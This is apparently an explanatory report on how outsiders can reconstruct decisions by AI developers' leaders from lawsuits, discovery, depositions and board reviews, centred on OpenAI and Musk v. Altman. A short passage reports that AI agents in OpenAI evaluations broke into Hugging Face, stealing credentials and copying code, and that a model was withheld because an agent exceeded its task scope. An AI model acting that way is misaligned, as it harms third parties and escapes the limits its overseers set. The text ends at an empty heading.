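# Evidence About Leadership Decisions Inside AI Developers

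## What has to be shown to reconstruct a leadership decision?

*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in Madhyamam Online, summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. According to the investigation, Microsoft tested the language model GPT-4 in 2022 on Bing search users in India who did not know about the test, before its partner OpenAI had released the model. It also reports that Microsoft ran the test without clearance from the two companies' joint board, which was supposed to review such models first.

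OpenAI is an AI developer, a company that trains and releases AI models; Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are others. A leadership decision is a choice that directors or senior executives of such a company make or knowingly leave unmade, for example to release a model, skip a review or cut a team's resources. When an AI system causes harm, part of the cause may lie in choices like these, and outsiders then have to piece them together from lawsuits, reviews, leaks and filings. An investigator has to establish six things:

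1. who had the authority to decide, on paper and in practice
2. what those people knew, and when they learned it
3. which options they had at the time
4. what they chose, including a choice to do nothing
5. which reasons they gave then, and which they gave later
6. what they stood to gain or lose

For the Indian test, the press account covers only part of this list. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, yet its leadership reportedly did not hear of it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from someone more junior, but confirming that would require the advice itself, with its date and sender. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. How to interpret his silence depends on whether he already knew about the test.

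Company statements are often too general to help with questions like that. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the review process of their joint Deployment Safety Board on GPT-4. That statement would be true if the board had reviewed the model at any point before its public launch in 2023, even if the Indian test had skipped the review.

Options are harder to recover, since people seldom write down what they decided against. In a partial exception from 2024, Sun Journal reported an OpenAI representative as saying that he and company leaders had agreed before the launch of GPT-4o that if safety tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that staff had already tested. If so, the leaders had an option between launching the new version and launching nothing. However, the account comes from the company itself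 and was given after the event.

Sometimes the decision and the reason are public from the start. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the problem was an agent that did not stay within the scope of its tasks. From such an announcement alone, an outsider cannot tell who argued for what, or how long the leaders had known of the problem.

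The financial interests of companies are easier to find than those of individuals. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists who owned its for-profit company at the close of a restructuring in October 2025: Microsoft held about 27%, the nonprofit that controls the company held 26% (then worth about $130 billion), and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Reconstructing a decision made in 2022 would require the stakes held in 2022 instead. A financial interest is evidence that someone had a motive, but it doesn't show that they acted on it.

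### Who decides what

OpenAI is the best example for learning about the decision-making bodies, partly because so much about it has become public. It consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The company is a public benefit corporation, a type of business that must advance a stated mission as well as serve its owners.

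The OpenAI Foundation and the company have nearly the same board members. At the restructuring, the one exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist on the Foundation's board who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation has since given the same position to Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's AI standards center. Two Foundation directors therefore have no seat on the company's board, which is the minimum under the conditions listed in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025).

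The overlap matters to an investigator because directors are allowed to consider different things in different decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state let the restructuring go ahead, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. This restriction does not apply to ordinary business. The reasons directors could properly have had in deciding on a launch therefore depend on whether it counted as a safety matter.

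OpenAI's chief executive holds most of the power over releases. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for models that might cause severe harm, staff report on what a model can do and, if it crosses a danger threshold, on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, assesses these reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so a release it covers should have left a record of the advice the leadership acted on.

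The board's check on the chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of Foundation directors that Kolter chairs. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024, it gave the committee authority, along with the full board, to delay a launch. More explicitly, the California agreement lets the committee halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. The group also points out that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework to reflect the power to halt a release. Under the framework's wording, the committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them. So even who had authority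 on paper can differ slightly from one document to another.

Formal authority is also of little use to people who hear of a decision too late. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

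Some decisions never reach an executive. When a model misbehaves during a test, on-call staff judge how serious the problem is and decide whether to stop the work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers to an internal plan for grading incidents and notifying the right teams. It does not specify how severe an incident must be before an executive has to be told.

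Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own evaluations and advised that it did not need to be stopped. In July, agents from OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Letting the evaluation run was a leadership decision if a senior executive read the advice and agreed, but a staff decision if the advice went no further than the responders. Not For Private Gain could not establish from public information whether the Safety and Security Committee had played any part.

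These rules change over time, and an investigator has to apply the ones in force when the decision was made. When Microsoft ran the Indian test in 2022, the Safety and Security Committee did not exist, and the relevant reviewer was the Deployment Safety Board. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the April 2025 framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

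### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman as chief executive, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). It also removed him and Greg Brockman, the chair, as directors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly became chief executive. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that Brockman quit in protest, hundreds of employees signed a letter asking for the two men back, and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. On November 21 OpenAI decided to rehire them. McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed. In March 2024 Altman regained his board seat, and OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed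 the firing to a loss of trust and ruled out product safety concerns as a cause. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article on the 2026 trial, nevertheless lists the Indian GPT-4 test among the red flags that led to the firing.

### Decision, contribution and liability

An investigator needs separate evidence to show that leaders made a certain decision, that the decision contributed to a harm, and that somebody is legally liable. Public argument often treats these as one finding.

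Showing that a decision contributed to an outcome requires comparing what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise. Skipping a review makes a difference only if the review had a fair chance of catching the fault and the leaders would have acted on the result. The Deployment Safety Board might have cleared GPT-4 for the test in India without changing anything, and the missing clearance is not evidence that any user was harmed.

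Agents plainly harmed Hugging Face by stealing its internal credentials and copying private code. The break-in came after OpenAI had paused its cyber evaluations and resumed them on July 7, so keeping them paused would very likely have prevented it. But outsiders lack evidence of who chose to resume them and whether anyone senior took part.

Liability depends on law as well as fact, including whether the defendant owed a duty to the person suing and whether the deadline to sue has passed. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for $150 billion, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose for profit. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle whether a particular model skipped a safety review, and the sworn testimony on that point can still be used.

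A developer can also be liable when no harm has occurred. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, if it fails to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework. The company has named a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with that law in the United States. Naming the subsidiary gives regulators an entity to pursue but does little to help identify the person who made a decision.

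### Records, testimony and legal tools

The most valuable evidence is usually a contemporaneous record, a document or message made at the time of the events, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Witnesses who testify later know the outcome and have often forgotten details. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from the Musk case, a lawyer asks Sutskever what a director had said that caused him to prepare a memo before Altman's firing. Sutskever could not remember the exact words, but he remembered a question about whether he had screenshots, and that one or more of the independent directors had asked him to collect them.

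Those screenshots would be better evidence of the original exchanges than anything he could recall under questioning. But the directors had asked for material that supported what they were already discussing, so a careful reader would also want to see the surrounding messages.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that its content is true. US courts exclude much of it because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker, but they allow many exceptions, and a plaintiff can normally use a defendant's own words against him. Dupré reports that Murati testified in the Musk case that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth. She heard Altman speak, so she is a direct witness to what he told her, but not to what the lawyers had told him.

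Historians and journalists may use hearsay freely, but they should count how many people a statement has passed through. For example, Madhyamam Online's account of the Indian test summarizes another publication's interviews and documents.

Much of the best evidence comes out only because people are legally compelled to disclose it. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other, and third parties, to hand over documents and answer questions. It includes depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial and a court reporter records every word. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony, and some public authorities can issue an investigative subpoena before suing anyone. A judge may issue a protective order restricting who sees the material.

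Privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers made to obtain legal advice, also limits the available evidence. In Murati's example, the most direct evidence would be whatever OpenAI's lawyers wrote about the safety board, and a company can refuse to produce that kind of document. But it cannot use privilege to hide whether a review took place.

The table compares the main sources. The times are rough, and they lean heavily on what has happened at OpenAI.

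| Source | Who can compel the material | Who controls its release | Usual time until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Each side, through discovery, under a judge's supervision | The parties and the judge | About two years from filing, if the case reaches trial |
| Board-commissioned review | Normally nobody outside the company | The board | Months for a summary; the full findings may never appear |
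| Incident report | Regulators, where a reporting law applies | The AI developer, apart from reports it must file | Days to months |
| Employee disclosure | Nobody, unless a court or authority calls the employee to testify | The employee and whoever publishes the material | Anything from days to years |
| Regulator's or legislature's demand | The authority, often by subpoena | The authority, within confidentiality rules | Often a year or more, and sometimes never |
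| Financial record | Securities regulators, courts, and investors with a right to information | The company, apart from filings the law makes public | Every quarter for listed US companies; irregular for private ones |

WilmerHale began its review on December 8, 2023, and OpenAI published the summary three months later. Murati's sworn account of the same crisis became public in May 2026, two and a half years after the events. The New Yorker published its account of the Indian test more than three years after the test took place.

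## What can a lawsuit force an AI developer to reveal?

*Musk v. Altman* went from complaint to verdict, so it shows what outsiders can learn at each stage of a US civil lawsuit. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit.

### Surviving dismissal

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's accusations and the legal claims based on them. The complaint is usually public, but it is not evidence. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the accusations, even if true, do not describe a breach of the law. These arguments and the judge's ruling are normally public too. If the judge dismisses every claim, the plaintiff will probably never see the defendant's internal documents.

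Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, then started again in federal court that August. In August 2025 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed his racketeering claims. According to *Musk v. Altman et al*, a timeline by the legal news service Law360, she found that he had not given details of the criminal enterprise he accused the companies of running. His claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust (a legal duty to use donated money for the donor's intended purpose) survived, and they determined what he could ask to see.

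### Document requests and the relevance test

Each side sends the other written requests for categories of documents, such as all messages between directors about a certain meeting. Under the federal rules, a party can ask for any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and worth the cost of finding, given what is at stake. The relevance test is easy to pass because a document doesn't have to prove anything by itself.

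A party has to hand over what it controls, which can include more than its own files. In July 2025 the court in *Musk v. Altman* found that Musk controlled his email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, though neither company was a party to the lawsuit. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the New York Times asked for direct messages that employees had sent on X. OpenAI replied that California law prohibits employers from requesting access to their employees' social media accounts, but the judge ordered it to produce some of the messages, SDNY Blog reported. These orders matter because executives may discuss a decision on whichever account is most convenient.

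When a party refuses a request, the other side can file a motion to compel, which asks the court to order the party to comply. A magistrate judge, who handles preliminary matters for the main judge, usually decides. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Altman's firing. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that he considered them relevant to Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's planned restructuring. He also allowed Musk to investigate alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman.

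In September OpenAI lost another dispute, over planning documents for its shift to a for-profit business. It had argued that the documents could influence a future takeover bid by Musk or future investments by Microsoft. In August the court had also stopped OpenAI, at least for the time being, from seeking more information from Musk about his $97.4 billion offer to buy the company.

Lawyers exchange most of this material without filing it in court. Outsiders can read the motions and orders, which may reveal that a category of documents exists and why a judge considers it relevant. In July 2025, for example, they could learn that OpenAI had to hand over documents about the firing, but they couldn't read them. Some messages became public when Musk's lawyers filed them in November. In one, from February 2023, Altman asked Shivon Zilis, the former director, whether he should publicly praise Musk.

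### Questioning people and companies

By default, a lawyer has up to seven hours to question a witness in a deposition. The witness's lawyer can object, but the witness normally still has to answer unless the objection concerns privilege. People who have left the company can be hard to reach. In October 2025 Musk's lawyers told the court they had tried 11 times to serve Murati with a subpoena in person. Hixson allowed them to send it by Federal Express.

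Depositions can also reveal documents that nobody knew to request. Before firing Altman, OpenAI's directors had reviewed a memo about Brockman. The public knew only that it was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think a copy survived until they questioned Sutskever and learned that one did. In October 2025 Hixson ordered him to produce the memo and to sit for a second deposition, about his financial stake in OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo'* (2025) reports that on October 31 Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order to produce the memo.

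The memo helps reconstruct the firing because the directors read it before they made their decision, but it doesn't show that they believed it. It is also easy to misidentify the memo's author. An earlier summary, MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo'* (2025), described it as written by Brockman, while the later one described it as about him. This matters because a memo by Brockman would be evidence of his own views, whereas a memo about him is evidence of what a colleague alleged and what the directors had been told.

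Sutskever did not readily comply. Law360 reports that he limited what he would discuss at the second deposition and set conditions on the document. Hixson declined to let Musk begin contempt proceedings, but a few days later Gonzalez Rogers admonished Sutskever for continuing to contest the order.

A plaintiff can also question the company itself. The plaintiff lists the topics, and the company chooses someone to speak for it. Unlike an ordinary witness, this person must prepare by finding out what the company knows about those topics. This is often the best way to ask who approved a project or where its records are.

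Questioning a witness chosen by the company does not always produce answers. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI chose an employee, Vinnie Monaco, to answer questions about Project Giraffe, reportedly an effort to stop its models from reproducing text they had learned from. *OpenAI Witness Was Unprepared In IP MDL Depo, Judge Finds* (Varona, 2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that he was not properly prepared and that his lawyers' repeated objections had obstructed the questioning. The law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that she ordered him to answer questions for another three and a half hours. A company's witness can fail to know an answer because the company has no record of it or because nobody looked for one.

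The public cannot usually attend a deposition. The transcript stays with the lawyers until one of them files part of it with the court or reads from it at trial.

### How private evidence becomes public

In a large case, the parties normally exchange documents under a protective order. They mark sensitive material as confidential, and recipients may use it only for the lawsuit. For example, OpenAI had to give the copyright plaintiffs 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations under a strict confidentiality order, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

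When a party uses a document to persuade the judge, it has to file the document with the court, and the public has a presumptive right to read court files. A company that wants to keep a page secret has to ask the judge to seal it and give a reason. The judge may seal a page to protect trade secrets, but normally won't do so just to spare the company embarrassment.

A defendant that tries to avoid a trial can make a lot of evidence public, because both sides have to show the judge evidence to argue over whether a trial is needed. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft asked for summary judgment in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Thousands of pages became public in early January 2026, around the time of the hearing. They included parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman,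 Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley, according to Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

On January 15, Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Her decision meant that a jury could reasonably disagree about the facts, not that she thought Musk was right.

The January release included only parts of the depositions. A lawyer who quotes a damaging answer has little reason to include the next page, where the witness may have qualified it. The other side often files that page, but only if it helps their case.

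### What the jury could see

Jury selection began on April 27, 2026, and witnesses began testifying the next day. The trial was the most open stage of the case. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required lawyers to publish each exhibit that the court admitted by 3 p.m. that day. The court also streamed live audio starting May 4, after Musk had finished testifying, but prohibited recording.

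The trial covered much less material than discovery had. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their case and Microsoft had eight, including opening and closing statements. The lawyers could only use exhibits and witnesses from lists they had submitted in advance, unless the judge approved an additional witness. The January release alone had run to thousands of pages, while *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes submitted as evidence.

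The rules of evidence narrowed the material further. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's firing and the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted it. The article was hearsay, since none of the trial witnesses had written it. But lawyers could question Toner about an article she and McCauley had written for The Economist, because Toner could testify about her own statements.

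The judge also excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he left in May 2024. Musk said the posts would show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn sooner, but the judge pointed out that Musk had already said he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had made that turn. The jury could hear that OpenAI had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not what the attorneys general decided. Witnesses could mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but could not present WilmerHale's review as an independent investigation.

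These rulings are not findings that the material is false, and the executive's posts are still evidence of the reasons he gave in 2024.

Safety was a side issue in the case. Musk called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert witness, and the judge allowed him to testify that AI companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks. Russell had not offered an opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, and the judge didn't think he needed to, since the case was about whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments.

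### A verdict about timing

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline set by the statute of limitations. He had filed the federal lawsuit in August 2024. The cut-off for harm was August 2021 for his first claim, and August 2022 and November 2021 for the other two, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that the harm Musk complained of had come before those dates, and that he had known about the behavior at issue as early as 2021.

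The jury was advisory, so its verdict was a recommendation and the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, made the final decision. She accepted the verdict the same day. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed.

A late claim fails regardless of what the defendant did, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had made Musk a binding promise, broken it, or unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jury had not found this. Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but the jury had not found that either.

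Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline ran out was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report that he filed the appeal or that a court has since ruled on the verdict, though only the court's docket could confirm this. In July 2026, his company xAI appealed the dismissal of a separate lawsuit against OpenAI about trade secrets.

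### The records that came out

The case produced several kinds of record, and they cover different periods.

| Kind of record | Example | Period covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and texts | The founders' emails; texts between Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about possibly buying OpenAI | 2015 to 2025, with gaps | They leave out what people said in person or by phone |
| Private journal | Brockman's diary | Mainly OpenAI's early years | It gives one person's thoughts, perhaps on one day |
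| Board papers | The memo about Brockman | Before the firing in November 2023 | They don't show which parts persuaded the directors |
| Planning documents | OpenAI's plans for its for-profit shift | Up to 2025 | A company may produce them without their ever becoming public |
| Depositions | Altman, Murati, Toner and others | Recorded in 2025, about events years earlier | Witnesses forget, and know how things turned out |
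| Trial testimony | Musk, Altman, Brockman, Nadella and others | Given in April and May 2026, about events since 2015 | Lawyers choose the questions |

Journals are especially useful evidence of motive, since the writer had less reason to write for an audience. The Ringer (2026) quotes an entry in which Brockman wondered when he would have a chance to "be free and truly own my destiny". The entry is evidence that he wanted this, but not that he acted on it.

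Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to have produced the most evidence about the company's founding, Sam Altman's 2023 firing and the later restructuring, the events that mattered most to Musk's claims. It produced much less about ordinary product and research decisions between 2019 and 2022. Someone investigating why Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India would have to rely on the few witnesses lawyers happened to ask about it.

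### From one lawsuit to the next

When one lawsuit reveals that a document exists, lawyers in other cases can ask for it. A large group of authors and news organizations, including the New York Times, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York. They have used the Musk case as a guide to what is in OpenAI's files.

In January 2026, News and Class Plaintiffs (2026) asked Wang for two memos by Sutskever, the depositions of OpenAI's witnesses in the Musk case, and Brockman's journal. In February, OpenAI called the request for the journal a "severe invasion of privacy", even though excerpts were already public. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI on March 9 to hand over portions of the journal.

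The depositions came next. On May 21, three days after the verdict, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the transcripts of Altman, Brockman, Nadella and the witness who had testified on OpenAI's behalf. According to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026), she gave two reasons:

- The depositions were relevant to OpenAI's efforts to commercialize its technology. Courts consider commercial purpose when they decide whether copying is fair use, meaning that it is lawful without permission.
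- The plaintiffs could compare the transcripts with what the same witnesses said later. Executives who change their account can expect a lawyer to read the earlier one back to them.

OpenAI produced the transcripts but not the exhibits that lawyers had shown the witnesses, so a reader might see Altman's answer to a question about an email but not the email itself. In a handwritten order, Wang gave OpenAI until 5 p.m. the next day to produce the exhibits or face sanctions of $100 per day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026). The sum was small for OpenAI, but ignoring a court order could have led to heavier penalties.

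Rulings from one lawsuit, like documents, can be used in another. In 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas relied on the California ruling about Musk's email when it ordered a search of his Tesla and SpaceX accounts. This time OpenAI requested the messages. The order also covered relevant messages in his other text accounts and on XChat, X's messaging service.

The copyright plaintiffs' access to Brockman's journal does not extend to the public. The New York case has since reached the summary judgment stage, and the parties have been asking for more time to make sealing requests. More of the journal could become public if someone cites it in the summary judgment filings and the judge refuses to seal it. Otherwise, the plaintiffs' lawyers may be the only outsiders who ever read the rest.

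### Copyright cases against Meta and Anthropic

Authors have also sued Meta and Anthropic over their use of pirated books. Court documents from these cases link senior people to particular decisions.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a filing that became public in January 2025 quoted an internal memo about LibGen, an online library of pirated books. According to the memo, Meta's AI team had received approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after an escalation to "MZ", which the plaintiffs took to mean Mark Zuckerberg. This is strong evidence that the question reached the top of the company. The quoted wording does not show whether Zuckerberg personally gave the approval or what staff had told him about the alternatives.

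In his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote that co-founder Ben Mann downloaded millions of books from LibGen in 2021, knowing that they were pirated. Alsup also cited chief executive Dario Amodei's wish to avoid the "slog" of acquiring books legally. The ruling thus shows who acted, when, why and what the alternative was, although it is a judge's summary and not the full set of documents.

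Neither case led to a trial on these decisions. In June 2025 the judge in *Kadrey* ruled in Meta's favor on the use of the authors' books for training, mainly because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their work. Alsup found that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude model was fair use (Simon, Chang and colleagues, *Fair Use or Foul Play*, 2026). He left the question of the pirated copies in Anthropic's central library for trial, but Anthropic settled with the authors first. A jury could still have found in Anthropic's favor on those copies, according to *Has Magistrate Judge overread the Bartz v. Anthropic fair use decision* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Because of the settlement, Mann and Amodei never had to explain the downloads to a jury.

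The copyright cases show how leaders weighed legal risk and cost when they needed training data. They contain little about how the same leaders weighed the danger of releasing a model, because the plaintiffs had no reason to ask about it.

### What lawyers have no reason to ask

Lawyers look for evidence that helps them win. Musk got the documents about Altman's firing because they were relevant to a claim about charity and fraud. If the directors had discussed the safety of a particular model in the same week, his lawyers would have had reason to seek records of that discussion only if it suggested that OpenAI had put profit before its mission.

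The defense a company raises also affects what a lawsuit reveals. OpenAI argued that Musk had waited too long to sue, so both sides had to spend time on what he knew and when. This is one reason so much of the trial concerned Zilis, who had passed information about OpenAI to Musk after he left. Her testimony is valuable evidence of what Musk knew, but it may reveal little about a decision to release a model.

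A defendant can sometimes keep a subject out of the trial by giving up an argument. In the copyright case, OpenAI said it would not offer evidence of its own state of mind, which helped keep its lawyers' messages privileged, according to JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved*.

Having two hostile sides corrects some of this bias, since each can expose what the other leaves out. But both may ignore a fact that helps neither. Musk runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and he may not have wanted a court to examine what precautions an AI developer should take before a release. If the trial exhibits contain nothing on a subject, an investigator should therefore check whether either side would have gained from raising it.

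Many decisions never lead to a lawsuit, because a plaintiff has to know about the decision, have a legal claim and be able to pay for years of litigation. The people in India who used Bing in 2022 without knowing it was running GPT-4 could hardly have sued over a missing safety review.

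## What do board-commissioned reviews tell outsiders?

A company's directors can investigate its conduct without waiting for anyone to sue. In a board-commissioned review, they usually hire a law firm, tell it what to examine and decide how much of the result to publish. That amount varies widely. In January 2024 Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, released a report of more than 100 pages on its response to a crash. Six weeks later OpenAI released a summary of a few hundred words on its review of Sam Altman's firing.

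### How a review works

The board often assigns the review to a special committee, a small group of directors who ideally had no part in the events. The committee chooses a law firm, agrees with it on the scope and receives the results. The firm's client is the company, so the lawyers owe their duties to it rather than to the public, the staff or the executive whose conduct they are examining.

The lawyers first make sure the company keeps the relevant records. Then they collect emails, chat messages and board papers, search them by name, date and keyword, and interview witnesses. They have no subpoena power. A company can order its employees to cooperate, but people who have left can refuse.

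When a review ends, the lawyers either write a report or brief the committee orally. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said that boards favor law firms partly because privilege protects what the firms find, and that publicizing the findings generally isn't in a company's interest. An oral briefing protects the company further because it leaves no written report that could leak. It also leaves no report for a judge to order the company to produce if the judge rejects the claim of privilege. The findings may then exist only in the lawyers' notes, the board's minutes and the directors' memories.

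De Bretteville said these reviews are meant to identify compliance failures and head off complaints that the board did nothing. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said OpenAI's review felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. Such a review can still be accurate, but a board that mainly wants to restore confidence has little reason to ask for a finding on every allegation.

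### The review of Altman's firing

OpenAI hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, three weeks after Altman's firing. Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, another new director, interviewed several firms before choosing WilmerHale partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Taylor and Summers also chaired the special committee.

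Neither committee member had been on the board that fired Altman, so they weren't judging their own decision. But OpenAI had decided to rehire Altman and Brockman more than two weeks before the review began. If WilmerHale had found serious misconduct, the committee would have had to consider removing Altman a second time, soon after hundreds of employees demanded his return.

OpenAI said the review covered the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and of Altman as chief executive. It said WilmerHale looked at management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that the firm identified itself. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives. That is a lot of evidence, but outsiders can't tell from the totals which executives the lawyers interviewed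 or whether they searched anyone's personal phone.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing
- the board's public statement of November 17 accurately described its decision and reasons
- the directors were not acting on worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners
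- the directors thought the firing would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilize the company
- they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns
- they acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal"

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to fire him, but that the directors had the discretion to do so. Conduct that does not oblige a board to fire a chief executive may still justify firing him. The finding that the board was not obliged to act would hold whether Altman had misled the directors several times or never. OpenAI did not publish a conclusion on any individual allegation.

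WilmerHale concluded that the directors had given their real reasons in the November 17 statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candor. That doesn't mean the firm agreed with those reasons, so this finding also doesn't settle whether Altman was honest.

Fortune (2024) pointed out that the summary contains no explanation for the loss of trust. Some of the explanation came out two years later in *Musk v. Altman*. Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

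This testimony is compatible with the summary, because WilmerHale ruled out concerns about statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not about statements to the board.

The finding on product safety is harder to interpret. According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which summarizes the New Yorker's investigation of Altman, Sutskever's memos included an allegation that Altman had lied about safety protocols. A director who read this could have worried about Altman's honesty, about safety or about both. WilmerHale may have ruled out safety as a cause because it treated the allegation purely as a matter of honesty, but this is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the firm's reasoning.

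The summary also contains no separate finding on Brockman's conduct, although the review covered his removal from the board and the directors had read a memo about him. OpenAI's board nevertheless expressed full confidence in both men, on the special committee's recommendation. The summary does not indicate that WilmerHale recommended keeping either man.

Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist in 2024, after Toner and Tasha McCauley had written there about events at OpenAI, and did not accept the former directors' claims. They wrote that commissioning an outside review had been their first step on being asked to join the board, and that its findings rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. The published finding addresses a different question, which is whether a safety concern motivated the directors. Neither statement addresses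 the complaint that Altman had been dishonest with the board.

### Is there a written report?

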